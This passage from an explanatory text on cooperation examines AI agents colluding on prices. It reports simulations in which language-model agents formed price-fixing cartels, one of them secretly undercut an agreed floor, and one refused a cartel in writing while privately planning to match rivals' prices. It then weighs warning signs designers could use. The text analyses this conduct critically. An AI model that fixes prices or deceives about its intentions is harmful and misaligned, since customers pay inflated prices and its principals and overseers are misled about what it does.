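Sellers that keep prices high are also cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense. Reece (2026) relays an example from an Andon Labs simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

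To see why this was tempting, suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and competition would lower the price to $1.60.

| Prices | Daily profit of the seller that considers undercutting | Daily profit of each other seller | Customers' total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 | $193.50 |
| One at $2.14, two at $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 | $192.60 |
| All at $1.60 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $144.00 |

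A seller that undercuts the others gains $38.10 on the first day. If the others then start a price war at $1.60, it earns $16.50 less each day than it did under the agreement, so three days of retaliation more than cancel the gain. Sellers that see each other's prices and expect to compete for weeks can therefore keep prices high in the same way the sensor buyers keep their orders down.

But the sensor buyers gain by avoiding rationing and a surcharge, while the sellers gain at their customers' expense. The agreement earns the three sellers a total of $49.50 a day more than they would earn under open competition, all of it paid by their customers. Real customers would lose more than the sellers gained, because some would go without a drink they would have bought at $1.60.

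Pricing software can reach this outcome without an agreement. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs couldn't exchange messages, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, both charged low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. Some forgiveness helps this kind of collusion last, just as it helps the sensor buyers recover from mistakes.

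Language models that can talk to each other often collude openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that every model tested in a series of eight-round auctions used the message channel to agree on and enforce price floors, although nothing in the prompts suggested it. Futurism reports that in an earlier Andon Labs test, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

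In its other business simulations, Andon Labs also found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that Fable 5 colludes more. But both models colluded often enough to worry a company that lets an agent set its prices.

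Claude Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar schemes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. Breaking a cartel's truce can help customers if it starts a price war, though Sol's betrayal saved them only a cent a bottle.

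### Whose approval should count

An agent that looks only at its own side's payoffs can't tell a cartel from a useful truce, because those payoffs don't include the effect on customers. Asking the principals wouldn't help, since the owners of all three vending machines would presumably welcome the extra profit. A better rule might be to cooperate only when the principals and everyone else affected would approve of the arrangement if they knew about it. The price floor fails this test because customers would object. The sacrifices of July 2026 also fail it, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face would have approved of them.

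Taken literally, this rule forbids too much. The sensor distributor might object to losing its surcharge, and a company that loses a contract would rather its rival hadn't bid. Objections should count only when they come from people who lose something they have a right to expect, and law or custom has to settle what that is. Customers have a right to expect competing sellers to set their prices independently, but a distributor has no similar right to expect its buyers to over-order.

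The answer can also change even if the agents' own payoffs stay the same. The two sensor buyers make different products, so their restraint does not obviously harm their customers. If both made thermostats, they could use an understanding about orders to limit the supply of thermostats, and customers would have good reason to object.

An agent can't consult everyone it might affect, so its designer needs simpler warning signs. One is that the arrangement depends on secrecy. The distributor already publishes the sensor orders, whereas Fable 5, according to NeuronFeed, refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Another is that the agents work for rivals in the same market. A buyer and a seller who treat each other fairly share the gains from their own trade, but rivals who agree on a price usually take money from their customers.

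Collusion without messages, like that of Calvano's programs, is harder to detect because there is no agreement to disclose. An agent that applied generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) to prices would keep its price high while its rival did, punish most price cuts and forgive a few, even if nobody had intended to form a cartel. A designer could forbid the agent to use prices as a reward or punishment and have it set them from costs and demand. But demand depends on what rivals charge, and a shop that matches a competitor's price cut may only be competing, which can look the same as retaliation to an outsider.
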